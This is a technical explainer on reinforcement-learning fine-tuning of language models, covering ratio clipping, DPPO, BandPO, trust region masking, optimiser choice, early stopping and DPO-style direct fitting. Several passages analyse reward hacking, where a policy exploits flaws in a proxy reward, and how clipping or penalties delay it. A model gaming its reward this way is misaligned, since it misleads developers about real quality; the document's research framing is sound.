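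DAPO, the GRPO variant from 2025, keeps the lower limit at 0.8 but raises the upper one to 1.28, which it calls Clip-Higher. The token with probability 0.01 may then reach 0.0128. In the BandPO experiments, this change raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions from 17.6% to 20.5%, and its pass@32 from 32.6% to 40.6%. It made no clear difference for a 7-billion-parameter model (49.0% and 48.4% accuracy).

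### Clip-low and clip-high

The two limits push entropy in opposite directions. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* derives the change in the next-token entropy H that clipping causes. With random rewards and natural gradient steps, it is proportional to

P_low (S_low − H) − P_high (S_high − H)

Here P_low is the probability of drawing a token whose ratio has fallen below the lower limit, and S_low is the average of −log π over such tokens. P_high and S_high are the same quantities for the upper limit. Since H is the average of −log π over all tokens, both brackets are positive when the tokens beyond the limits are rarer than average. In that case, clip-low raises entropy by stopping the probability of rare tokens from falling further, and clip-high lowers entropy by stopping it from rising further.

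The proof that the clipped tokens are the rare ones assumes that one next token dominates and that training takes a single gradient step on one sampled token. For a vocabulary of 150,000, the dominant token must have a probability of at least about 98.7%. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The theorem therefore covers most positions, but not the uncertain ones, which contribute most of the entropy. When a randomly initialised model, whose predictions are close to uniform, was trained with random rewards, its entropy stayed roughly constant, which shows that the dominance condition matters.

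When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on random rewards with both clipping limits at 0.2, clipping at the upper limit had a larger effect than clipping at the lower limit, and entropy fell. Adding a KL term to the loss did not change this. With true rewards on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, removing the upper limit raised entropy relative to the standard setting, and removing the lower limit reduced it. Even without the upper limit, entropy declined over the run, whereas it grew under the same setting with random rewards, so true rewards lower entropy on their own.

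In the cleanest test, the researchers copied a 3-billion-parameter model and its optimiser state, then changed only the clipping in the next update. Clip-low raised the average entropy per token by about 0.0005 and clip-high lowered it by about 0.0016, so the direction of each effect holds for the Adam-type optimiser that developers use.

In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing the upper limit raised average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5%, with standard deviations of nearly 3 points over three runs. Single-attempt accuracy stayed at 38%.

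### Do random rewards improve reasoning through clipping?

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained models on random rewards, and benchmark scores still rose. The gradient from a random reward averages to zero, so clipping is an obvious candidate for the cause. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* describes such gains as a predictable consequence of clipping's bias towards low entropy.

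That explanation is incomplete. Shao and colleagues saw clear gains for Qwen models and little or none for Llama and Olmo, but in the later experiments entropy fell in all three families, so lower entropy cannot be enough to raise scores. It may help only where the model's most likely answer is already right. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and two wrong ones 30% each, concentrating probability on the most likely answer raises accuracy, but the same change lowers accuracy if a wrong answer is the most likely. Chen and colleagues found that entropy rose under random rewards once they disabled clipping, which supports the link from clipping to entropy. Their finding does not establish the link from entropy to accuracy, so the role of clipping in these gains remains open.

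### Why the ratio is a poor measure of change

*Total variation* measures how much probability an update moves. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens, or equivalently half the average of |w − 1| over tokens drawn from the rollout policy. Clipping checks |w − 1| for a single sampled token, which is a very noisy estimate of that average.

In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, so clipping stops the change, although only about 1% of the total probability has moved. Clipping allows another token to fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.808, although this moves 19% of the probability. Rare tokens matter in practice, since 7.8% of the tokens that Yao and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base had a probability of 0.01 or less.

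Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), proposed by Qi and colleagues, keeps PPO's one-sided rule but replaces the test on the probability ratio with a test on the divergence between the current and rollout policies' next-token distributions. It removes a token's gradient only if this divergence already exceeds a threshold δ and the update would push the token's probability further from its value under the rollout policy. Computing the full divergence takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability.

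Li and colleagues' method, BandPO, uses a limit on the KL divergence between the whole distributions to calculate how far one token's probability could move. The table gives the range in which each rule leaves a token's gradient unchanged. The BandPO ranges are solutions to its equation at δ = 0.05.

| Old probability | Clipping, ε = 0.2 | DAPO | DPPO, δ = 0.15 | BandPO, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
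| 0.01 | 0.008–0.012 | 0.008–0.0128 | 0–0.16 | 0.00003–0.078 |
| 0.30 | 0.24–0.36 | 0.24–0.38 | 0.15–0.45 | 0.17–0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.72–1 | 0.72–1 | 0.75–1 | 0.78–0.97 |

Both new rules let the probability of a rare token rise or fall much further. Under DPPO, a token whose probability is below δ can drop almost to zero in one batch without triggering the mask, so it loses the protection that clip-low gave it.

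Qi and colleagues tested this trade-off by removing PPO's limits only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning, while removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster until entropy collapsed. Removing both worked best. The entropy results match the clip-low and clip-high theory, but the slow learning without the upper limit counts against DAPO's intuition that the upper limit is the main obstacle.

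BandPO had the highest average single-attempt accuracy on all four models tested. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, entropy settled around 0.2, compared with 0.02 under ordinary clipping, and accuracy reached 22.0%. But its lead on this model depends on the threshold δ. It scored 20.4% at δ = 0.03 and 20.3% at δ = 0.10, no better than the 20.5% reached with DAPO's clipping limits.

DPPO's stability is easier to judge, because Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, where a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close, while training without any mask collapsed. Masking only the negative-advantage updates on tokens whose probability had already fallen by more than 0.5 was enough to prevent the collapse. These updates, at most 0.5% of the total, therefore caused it.

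DPPO also increased scores from a learned reward model faster than GRPO did in two chat experiments. The faster increase may come from exploiting flaws in the reward model, so higher scores alone are not evidence of better answers.

### When the sampling and training software disagree

Developers usually generate samples with one program and compute gradients with another. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same sample, even with identical parameters, because they round numbers differently and add them in a different order. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, a tiny rounding difference can change which parts a token goes through.

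When separate programs handle sampling and training, rounding can make them assign different probabilities to the same token, so the ratio differs from 1 before any update. Clipping may discard a token because of this difference, and it does not limit the gradient when the advantage is negative and the ratio is large. For example, if the sampling program gave such a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900, and the gradient on that token is 900 times its normal size. When Li, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with separate sampling and training programs, ratio clipping increased the disagreement between the programs and lowered the score, compared with importance weights alone.

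A common workaround recomputes the old probabilities with the training program and clips against those. This makes the ratios look normal but leaves the mismatch in place. In Qi and colleagues' test, a method built this way collapsed, and so did DPPO when they anchored it to the recomputed probabilities. The limit has to be measured from the distribution that produced the samples.

*Trust region masking*, proposed by Li, Liu and colleagues, discards a whole response if the divergence of any token or the average across its tokens, depending on the version, exceeds a limit. Each version kept training stable in their runs. The theoretical guarantee requires every context the policy could reach to satisfy the limit, in which case the mask would remove nothing. For 4,096 tokens and a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats per token, the paper reduces the bound on the error in predicted improvement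 from 1,677 to 4.1. The guarantee applies only when the predicted improvement exceeds this bound, but with rewards between 0 and 1 no policy can improve by more than 1.

Whole-response masking also discards long responses more often than short ones. If each token has a 0.01% chance of breaking the limit, training discards about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token ones.

### Corrections to DPPO

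DPPO still uses a hard mask, so a token that has gone too far stays where it is. Yao and colleagues' alternative, DRPO, multiplies the gradient by a smooth weight instead. For updates that move a token away from the rollout policy, the weight is

1 − |π − π_rollout| / δ

The weight shrinks to zero at the threshold and turns negative beyond it, which reverses the update. DRPO matched or exceeded the best baseline in all six settings tested, including low-precision training, where ratio-based methods often collapsed. The paper attributes most of the gain to the reversal, but it lists a threshold of 12.5 for these runs. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so under the formula above the weight would never fall below 0.92 and no update would reverse. Unless the setting means something else in the code, the reversal cannot explain the results.

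DPPO also applies the same limit to every token, although changing an early token alters the context for every later one. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou et al., 2026) proposes CPPO, which loosens the allowed divergence from δ at the start of the response to 1.25δ at the end. It also keeps a running budget that lowers the limit whenever the preceding tokens have drifted too far on average. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three years of the AIME mathematics competition.

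| Rule | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with DAPO's limits | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Trust region masking, by worst token | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Trust region masking, by average | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO and DPPO used the same divergence measure and the same δ, so the comparison isolates the effect of where in the response each rule permits change. Assigning CPPO's position-dependent limits to random positions worked less well, which supports the explanation that early tokens matter more. But Mao and colleagues report each method's scores from the checkpoint that did best on the tests, which inflates all the scores, and the smaller differences may be noise. DPPO's advantage over ratio clipping is large on the two bigger models and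 negligible on Qwen3-1.7B.

### Effects on the final policy

Under ideal conditions, clipping, DPPO, BandPO and CPPO affect how penalised training reaches its optimum π* and how quickly, but they do not change the optimum, which β determines. At the first step on a fresh batch, every ratio is 1, so the gradient is that of the penalised objective. If the policy has reached π*, that gradient is zero and the policy stays there.

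Without a KL penalty, every split of probability between equally good answers is optimal, so the final split depends on the path training takes. Suppose a and b, the two good answers in the running example, are single tokens with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. If both rise to the limit on one batch, ratio clipping takes them to 0.36 and 0.12, which keeps the ratio at 3:1. DPPO with δ = 0.15 takes them to 0.45 and 0.25, a ratio of 1.8:1. Nothing later restores the original ratio, so the choice of rule can permanently change how varied the answers are.

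The entropy bias persists even with a KL penalty because of sampling noise. Clip-high and clip-low act on every batch that gets more than one gradient step, and the policy settles where their net effect balances that of the penalty. The smaller β is, the further this point can lie from π*. Taking one gradient step per batch would remove the bias, provided the sampling and training software agree, but it uses samples less efficiently. Discarding long responses also distorts the average gradient for as long as the software mismatch continues.

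Ratio clipping and trust regions delay reward exploitation more than they prevent it. If a cheat depends on one token with a probability of one in a million, ratio clipping at 1.2 needs at least 76 batches to raise that probability to 90%, assuming no step overshoots. DPPO with δ = 0.15 could do it in six. Clipping therefore gives developers more time to notice the cheat and stop the run, but only the KL penalty or a better reward discourages the cheat at the optimum.

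## What do the optimiser and the stopping point decide?

When training stops helps determine how far the policy has moved from the reference. Under one idealised optimiser, choosing when to stop is the same as choosing β. For now, we assume that training uses exact gradients, which avoids sampling noise, and that the policy stores one logit per output.

### Stopping as a penalty

The idealised optimiser is natural gradient ascent, whose update *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives in explicit form. For a single choice without a KL penalty, the update is

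π_(k+1)(y) = π_k(y) exp(η r(y)) / z_k

where η is the learning rate and z_k makes the probabilities sum to one. Every step multiplies an output's weight by the same factor, so t steps from the reference give

π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(ηt r(y))

This is the formula for π* with β = 1/(ηt), so wherever training stops, the policy is the exact optimum of a penalised objective, even though training includes no penalty. At η = 0.1, the running example reaches the optimum for β = 0.5 after 20 steps and for β = 0.1 after 100.

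The result also holds for token-by-token choices if the table has a row for every prefix and the steps are small. In the earlier example, opening X always earns 0.5 and opening Y earns 0 or 1. The first step leaves them equally likely because their expected rewards are equal. As the policy learns to continue Y well, Y's expected reward rises and later steps make Y more likely. At ηt = 10 the odds of Y over X are 74 to 1, the same as under the optimum for β = 0.1, whereas a single step of η = 10 would have left the odds even.

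If the objective does include a penalty β, solving the same equations in small steps shows that an early stop gives the optimum for a larger value:

β_stop = β / (1 − exp(−βηt))

At β = 0.001 and ηt = 10, β_stop is about 0.1. The policy would need an ηt in the thousands to come close to the optimum for the stated β. When the penalty is this weak, the stopping point has far more influence on the final policy than β does.

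### Ordinary gradient steps

Ordinary gradient ascent changes each logit by η π(y)(r(y) − mean reward). In the running example the mean reward starts at 0.4, so the first step moves a's logit by 0.18η, b's by 0.06η and c's by −0.24η, which widens the 3:1 ratio between the probabilities of a and b.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives that exp(−logit) changes at the rate −(r(y) − mean reward)/Z, where Z here is the sum of the exponentiated logits. If two outputs have equal rewards, the difference between their values of exp(−logit) never changes. In the running example, these values start at 3.33 for a and 10 for b, so they stay 6.67 apart. Training drives a's value towards zero and b's towards 6.67, so the ratio of a's probability to b's grows without limit. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*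 is right that this process ends in collapse, but the ratio grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

Stopping early limits the distortion but doesn't remove it. When the success rate reaches 83%, the same as under the optimum for β = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.72, 0.12 and 0.17, and the ratio of a to b is 6.2:1. This policy is only 0.03 nats from π*, but it produces b little more than half as often as π* does.

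With a KL penalty, full convergence restores the 3:1 ratio. In a numerical solution with β = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the ratio peaks at about 4:1 after about 65 steps and falls back to 3.1:1 by about step 350. The penalty pulls the ratio back with a strength proportional to β. A smaller β also lets the ratio climb higher first, so at β = 0.001 the return takes hundreds of thousands of steps. A run that stops sooner ends with a ratio above the optimum's 3:1.

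*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* found the same pattern with sampled gradients. In a toy task with three correct tokens, GRPO kept the total probability of correct answers high while the log ratio between the dominant token and a rarer one rose steadily. The collapse onto the dominant token was faster and more predictable when the starting probabilities were more uneven.

The multiplier π(y) also slows the growth of rare outputs, including exploits. Output d, for example, has a proxy reward of 3, but the reference produces it only once in a million attempts. Under the natural gradient, its probability rises from 29% at ηt = 6 to 75% at ηt = 7, so the developer has little time to react. Under the ordinary gradient, ηt must reach at least 500,000 before d dominates. This delay is useful if d is an exploit, but it would also hold back a correct proof. In a neural network, shared weights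 can shorten the delay.

### Plateaus

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that ordinary gradient ascent on a table of logits does reach the maximum reward. For a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, one best output and η = 0.4, the shortfall in reward after t steps is at most

1 / (c²t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best output has at any point in training. If c is 0.01, the formula guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after 100,000 steps. The 1/t rate cannot be improved in general, because for large t the shortfall is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the best output's lead over the second best.

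Their example has three outputs with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal within 100 steps. From 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, it needs more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best output. In this second case, both good outputs start with above-average rewards, but the second-best is five times as likely, so its probability grows much faster. Once it dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9. The best output then improves very slowly, because its update is scaled by both its tiny probability and an advantage of only about 0.1. The reward curve is nearly flat for thousands of steps, and a developer could easily mistake this for convergence.

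The natural gradient avoids this plateau. At the same learning rate, it raises the log ratio of the best output's probability to the second-best's by 0.04 per step, so the two are equally likely after 40 steps and the best is 99 times as likely after 155. The faster route can be worse if the output with a reward of 1 exploits a flaw in the reward and the one with 0.9 is legitimate, because the plateau would delay the exploitation.

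A penalty changes the rate of convergence. Mei and colleagues show that with an entropy bonus of strength β, each step multiplies the remaining error in the logits by at most 1 − βη × (the smallest output probability). The same bound holds for the KL penalty, which is equivalent to an entropy bonus with a fixed term, β log π_ref(y), added to each reward. In the running example, the smallest probability at the optimum is 0.17, so convergence is reasonably fast. A language model gives some responses probabilities below e^−1000, and for those the bound guarantees almost nothing. Errors on such responses hardly affect the optimality gap unless the responses are common under π*.

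Problems with many successive decisions can be far worse. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a chain of decisions with at most three options each. Even with exact gradients and a uniform starting policy, the number of steps needed to get within 0.07 of the best average value grows at least exponentially with the effective length of the task. The number of steps a decision needs to converge is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the number needed by the decision two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if one decision takes 1,000 steps, the decisions two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

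According to the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), the method becomes this slow when the policy gives the best action a probability close to zero. The chain was designed as a worst case, so it does not show that text generation behaves this way. Li and colleagues suggest that the contrast with the natural gradient helps explain why PPO and TRPO work well in practice. However, PPO for language models usually uses Adam, so the natural gradient's guarantees do not automatically apply.

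### One stopping point, many prompts

The natural gradient gives every prompt the same effective β at a given step. Its update for a table of logits does not depend on how often a prompt appears, and *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a convergence guarantee that also does not depend on the starting distribution. Under the ordinary gradient, a prompt's progress depends on how often it appears and how likely the policy already is to succeed on it.

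Suppose each prompt has one right answer with a reward of 1 and one wrong answer with a reward of 0. The table compares three prompts that appear equally often. Training stops at ηt = 20 for the ordinary gradient and ηt = 3.5 for the natural gradient, which makes their results agree for the prompt that starts with a 50% chance of the right answer.

| Success rate under the reference | Ordinary gradient | Effective β | Natural gradient | Effective β |
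|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.0 | 25% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 97.1% | 0.29 | 97.1% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 97.9% | 0.62 | 99.7% | 0.29 |

Stopping an ordinary gradient run thus acts like a strong penalty on hard prompts and a weak one on prompts of medium difficulty, so no single β describes the policy. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which reduces the imbalance by raising the initial speed on the 1% prompt from a twenty-fifth to a fifth of the speed on the 50% prompt.

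The extra restraint on hard prompts slows learning, but it also limits exploitation, because cheats can make up most of the passing answers on those prompts.

### What Adam changes

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and it moves the weight by about ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate. A weight with consistently small gradients therefore moves about as far as one with consistently large gradients.

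On a table of logits with exact gradients, Adam's division by √v would remove the distortion between tied answers. The gradient for a is always three times the gradient for b, and the division cancels that factor, so both logits move equally and the ratio stays at 3:1. But Adam does not follow the natural gradient's path either, because its first step would still raise both logits by the same amount if b had a reward of 1.1 instead of 1.

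The cancellation is only partial when gradients are estimated from samples. For a rare output, √v is then roughly proportional to the square root of the output's probability, so the likelier of two tied answers still moves faster. Moreover, in a neural network, no weight affects only one output.

Adam also makes the stopping point depend less on the reward. Doubling every reward doubles how far the natural gradient moves the log ratios in a given number of steps, but leaves Adam's steps almost unchanged. When a policy has solved most of its prompts and the gradients shrink, Adam scales its steps back up, so a larger share of each step can be noise.

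Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) omits these running averages and moves each weight in proportion to its sampled gradient. It has a poor reputation for training Transformers. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared SGD with AdamW in GRPO training on 35,000 mathematics problems. It also tested SGD with momentum, which keeps only m, and RMSProp, which keeps only v. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics and science benchmarks, with responses of up to 8,000 tokens.

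| Model | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

Most of these differences are small. Two of the six benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, so a single AIME problem shifts the average by more than half a point. The results support the claim that SGD can match AdamW here, but not a ranking of the four. SGD's lead was clearer on code with Qwen3-1.7B. Its average single-attempt accuracy was 8.7 points higher at a limit of 4,000 tokens, but its success rate within ten attempts was only 1.6 points higher. In a 500-step run on synthetic tasks, AdamW finished 0.6 to 1.5 points ahead.

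Mukherjee and colleagues offer two explanations for SGD's good results. The first is that √v varies less between weights in reinforcement learning, where its standard deviation was 22 times smaller than in supervised fine-tuning. But all the values were also lower, and Adam's relative step sizes depend on the ratios of √v between weights, so the smaller absolute spread is weak evidence for this explanation. The second is that past gradients are a poor guide to the next one in reinforcement learning. The cosine similarity between momentum and the current gradient was −0.007, compared with 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning. They attribute the low similarity to the changing policy and data, though sampling noise alone could make successive gradients nearly unrelated.

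SGD needed a much larger learning rate than AdamW. The product ηt is therefore not comparable across optimisers, and nobody can convert a language-model run's step count into an effective β. For a given optimiser, taking more steps at a lower learning rate reaches the same ηt with less random drift. In the two-answer drift model, 20 steps at η = 0.1 remove about 18% of the variety on average, while 200 steps at η = 0.01 remove about 2%.

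### Sparse changes to the weights

Reinforcement learning seems to change few weights noticeably. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after training with several algorithms. Training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. The changes were still spread over all layers and almost full-rank, unlike LoRA's low-rank updates.

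A KL penalty had little effect on this sparsity, which the 2025 study attributes mainly to training on text close to what the policy already produces. When the researchers retrained two models and let only the previously changed weights move, the results were nearly identical to the full runs. In the two models, 94.0% and 90.5% of weights matched within a tolerance of 10^−5, and all of them matched within 10^−4.

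The optimiser strongly affects how many weights change. In the 2026 comparison on Qwen3-8B, AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights, RMSProp 13.5%, and both versions of SGD about 0.01%. SGD's updates also had a much lower effective rank. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that dividing by √v, as AdamW and RMSProp do, enlarges small updates that would otherwise be lost to rounding.

Rounding makes all these figures harder to interpret. A 16-bit weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001. The training software also kept a 32-bit copy, in which smaller changes can build up, so the figures count the weights that moved enough to show after rounding, not all the weights that received a gradient.

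An update that changes few weights can still change the policy a lot. AdamW and SGD reached similar accuracy, although the number of weights they changed differed by a factor of several hundred. But policies with similar accuracy can divide their probability among correct answers differently. Measuring each policy's KL divergence from the reference would be more informative than counting the changed weights.

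### When stopping can replace the penalty

Early stopping can replace the KL penalty if the training path passes close to the optima for different values of β and if one value of β suits all prompts. The natural gradient meets the first condition when the policy is a table of logits and the gradients are exact. Ordinary gradient ascent does not, because it changes the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers. Stopping early cannot restore probability that an answer has already lost. A KL penalty can, but at the small values of β that developers often use, training may end long before this happens.

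The proxy reward keeps rising while a policy exploits it, so a developer needs an independent measure of true reward to know when to stop training. Even with that measure, the best stopping point for one prompt may be too late for another.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides evidence that the optimisation path affects how much a policy exploits the proxy reward. With reference resets like ProRL's, k rounds at β have the same ideal optimum as one run at β/k. In experiments, the two procedures reached similar proxy rewards, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The paper attributes the difference to optimisation dynamics.

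Under the natural gradient on a table of logits, k rounds of equal length give exactly the same policy as one run of the same total length at β/k, even if every round stops early. Incomplete convergence alone would therefore not explain the difference, which must come from something this idealised model leaves out, such as ordinary gradient steps, sampling noise or shared weights.

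## Do methods that fit the optimum directly come closer to it?

PPO and GRPO raise a score step by step and never use the formula for π*. Other methods train the network to match that formula directly, so comparing the two approaches can test the optimiser. If direct fitting closes the optimality gap with the same β, reward, data and network, the policy gradient caused the gap. If the gap remains, the cause is the network, the data or the target.

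Taking the logarithm of π* and rearranging gives

β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) = r(y) − β log Z

A fitting method replaces π* with the trained policy in the equation for the optimum, then trains that policy to make the two sides equal. For any given output, log Z is the only term that is hard to compute.

### Cancelling the constant with pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the equation for one answer from the equation for the other removes log Z:

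r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β log( π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁) ) − β log( π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂) )

DPO combines this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability sigmoid(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

−log sigmoid( β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) )

In the running example, a should beat c in 73% of comparisons. At β = 0.5, the average loss over many such labels is lowest when the ratio of a to c has risen from 0.5 to 3.7, their ratio under π*.

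Correct ratios determine the whole policy only if the comparisons connect all the outputs. If the data compares only a with c, the policies (0.62, 0.21, 0.17) and (0.037, 0.953, 0.01) have the same loss, although the first is π* and the second almost always produces b. Reaching π* also requires a network that can represent it and labels that occur in the Bradley–Terry proportions. If a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the ratio of the preferred output's probability to the rejected one's grows, and it never reaches a minimum.

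### When are DPO and RLHF equivalent?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods part ways when π* itself ranks the rejected answer at least as high as the preferred one. This happens when

log( π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻) ) ≤ −( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )/β

At β = 1 in the running example, π* produces the wrong answer c more than twice as often as the good answer b, because the reference favours c so strongly. DPO, trained on a single label marking b as preferred, keeps raising the probability of b relative to c beyond their ratio under π*.

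The condition for equivalence matters less for DPO's target than the theorem suggests. According to the paper's own appendix, the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever answer π* prefers. If b wins 73% of many comparisons with c, DPO's average loss is lowest when the ratio of b's probability to c's equals the ratio under π*, even at β = 1. If each pair has only one label, DPO pushes this ratio past its value under π*, even where the condition holds. One-sided labels therefore explain the divergence better than a poor reference does.

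On Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, 45.5% of preference pairs violated the condition. The reward term averaged 0.20 nats, while the reference's log ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7. That average implies a reward difference of 0.02, which corresponds to a 50.5% win rate under the Bradley–Terry model, so the reward scores were probably on the wrong scale for this calculation. But even a difference of 1 would add only 10 nats, and many pairs would still fail. Differences in length may account for much of the spread, since every extra token lowers a response's probability. On pairs that violate the condition, the objective makes π* give the worse answer a higher probability.

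DPO can also slow down before it reverses the reference's ranking of two answers. Its update on a pair is proportional to sigmoid(−u), where u is the quantity inside the sigmoid in the loss. This factor starts at 0.5 and, for a pair whose reference log ratio is −47, falls to 0.009 by the time the two answers are equally likely under the policy.

The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a margin that keeps the update strong. Yang and colleagues tested it with a reference they had deliberately spoiled by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% of the data. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, CPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.6%, compared with 17.2% for DPO. CPO rewards the policy for preferring the chosen answer, so it has a different optimum. Its higher win rate is evidence that the original π* is a poor target when the reference is bad, but little evidence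 of which method came closer to that target.

### When preferred answers become less likely

DPO's loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's, so both probabilities can fall while the loss improves. In the policy (0.037, 0.953, 0.01), the preferred answer a has dropped from 30% to under 4%. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and found that probability can move from preferred answers to answers with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe prompts can make it less safe. The risk is greatest when the preferred and rejected answers are similar. The researchers' CHES score measures this similarity from the network's internal representations, and removing high-scoring pairs prevented the harm.

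However, a fall in a preferred answer's probability is not always a training error. Later work on a method that does not cancel log Z found the same fall, often because matching the target required it.

### Quantile rewards make the constant known

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, replace the reward with its rank among the reference's outputs:

R_q(y) = the probability that a reference output scores no higher than y

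If ties are rare, R_q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the reference's outputs, whatever the original reward looked like. The constant is then the same for every prompt:

Z_q = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β( exp(1/β) − 1 )

QRPO minimises the average of

( R_q(y) − β log Z_q − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) )²

over any collection of outputs, without needing pairs. Estimating log Z for the original reward would be hopeless by comparison. For normally distributed rewards at β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples.

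If the normalizing constant Z is known, the loss can determine probabilities as well as their ratios. If we knew Z for the original reward in the running example, fitting only a and c would set their probabilities to 0.62 and 0.17, leaving 0.21 for b. With many unseen outputs, the loss would determine only their combined probability.

Using quantile rewards changes the target. In the running example, c has a quantile reward of 0.6, while a and b have 1, so the reward difference shrinks from 1 to 0.4. At β = 0.5, the new optimum succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 83% under the original reward. When ties are rare, the new optimum can multiply an output's reference probability by at most about 1/β. At β = 0.1, an output that the reference produces once in a million attempts can reach a probability of only about 0.001%, however high its original score and whether it is an exploit or a correct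 proof.

The formula also gives a threshold for displacement. Starting from the reference, the loss raises an output's probability only if R_q exceeds β log Z_q. This threshold is 0.77 at β = 0.1, 0.95 at β = 0.01 and 0.99 at β = 0.001. In one preference dataset, the chosen answers had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At β = 0.1, the chosen answers became more likely after an initial dip. At β = 0.01 and below, both kinds became less likely, as expected from the threshold. The loss covers only the outputs in the data, so the target does not control where the freed probability goes. Matrenok and colleagues saw small-β runs improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply, which they attribute to this lack of control.

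They trained 225 models with each of four methods. REBEL fits the difference between two log ratios to the difference in reward. SimPO drops the reference and scores answers by their average log probability per token, so it does not target π*. For the best model from each method, the chat rows give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last row gives the percentage of test cases passed.

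| Model and training data | DPO | REBEL | SimPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 39.5 | 47.0 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode programming | 30.2 | 26.1 | 22.3 | 32.7 |

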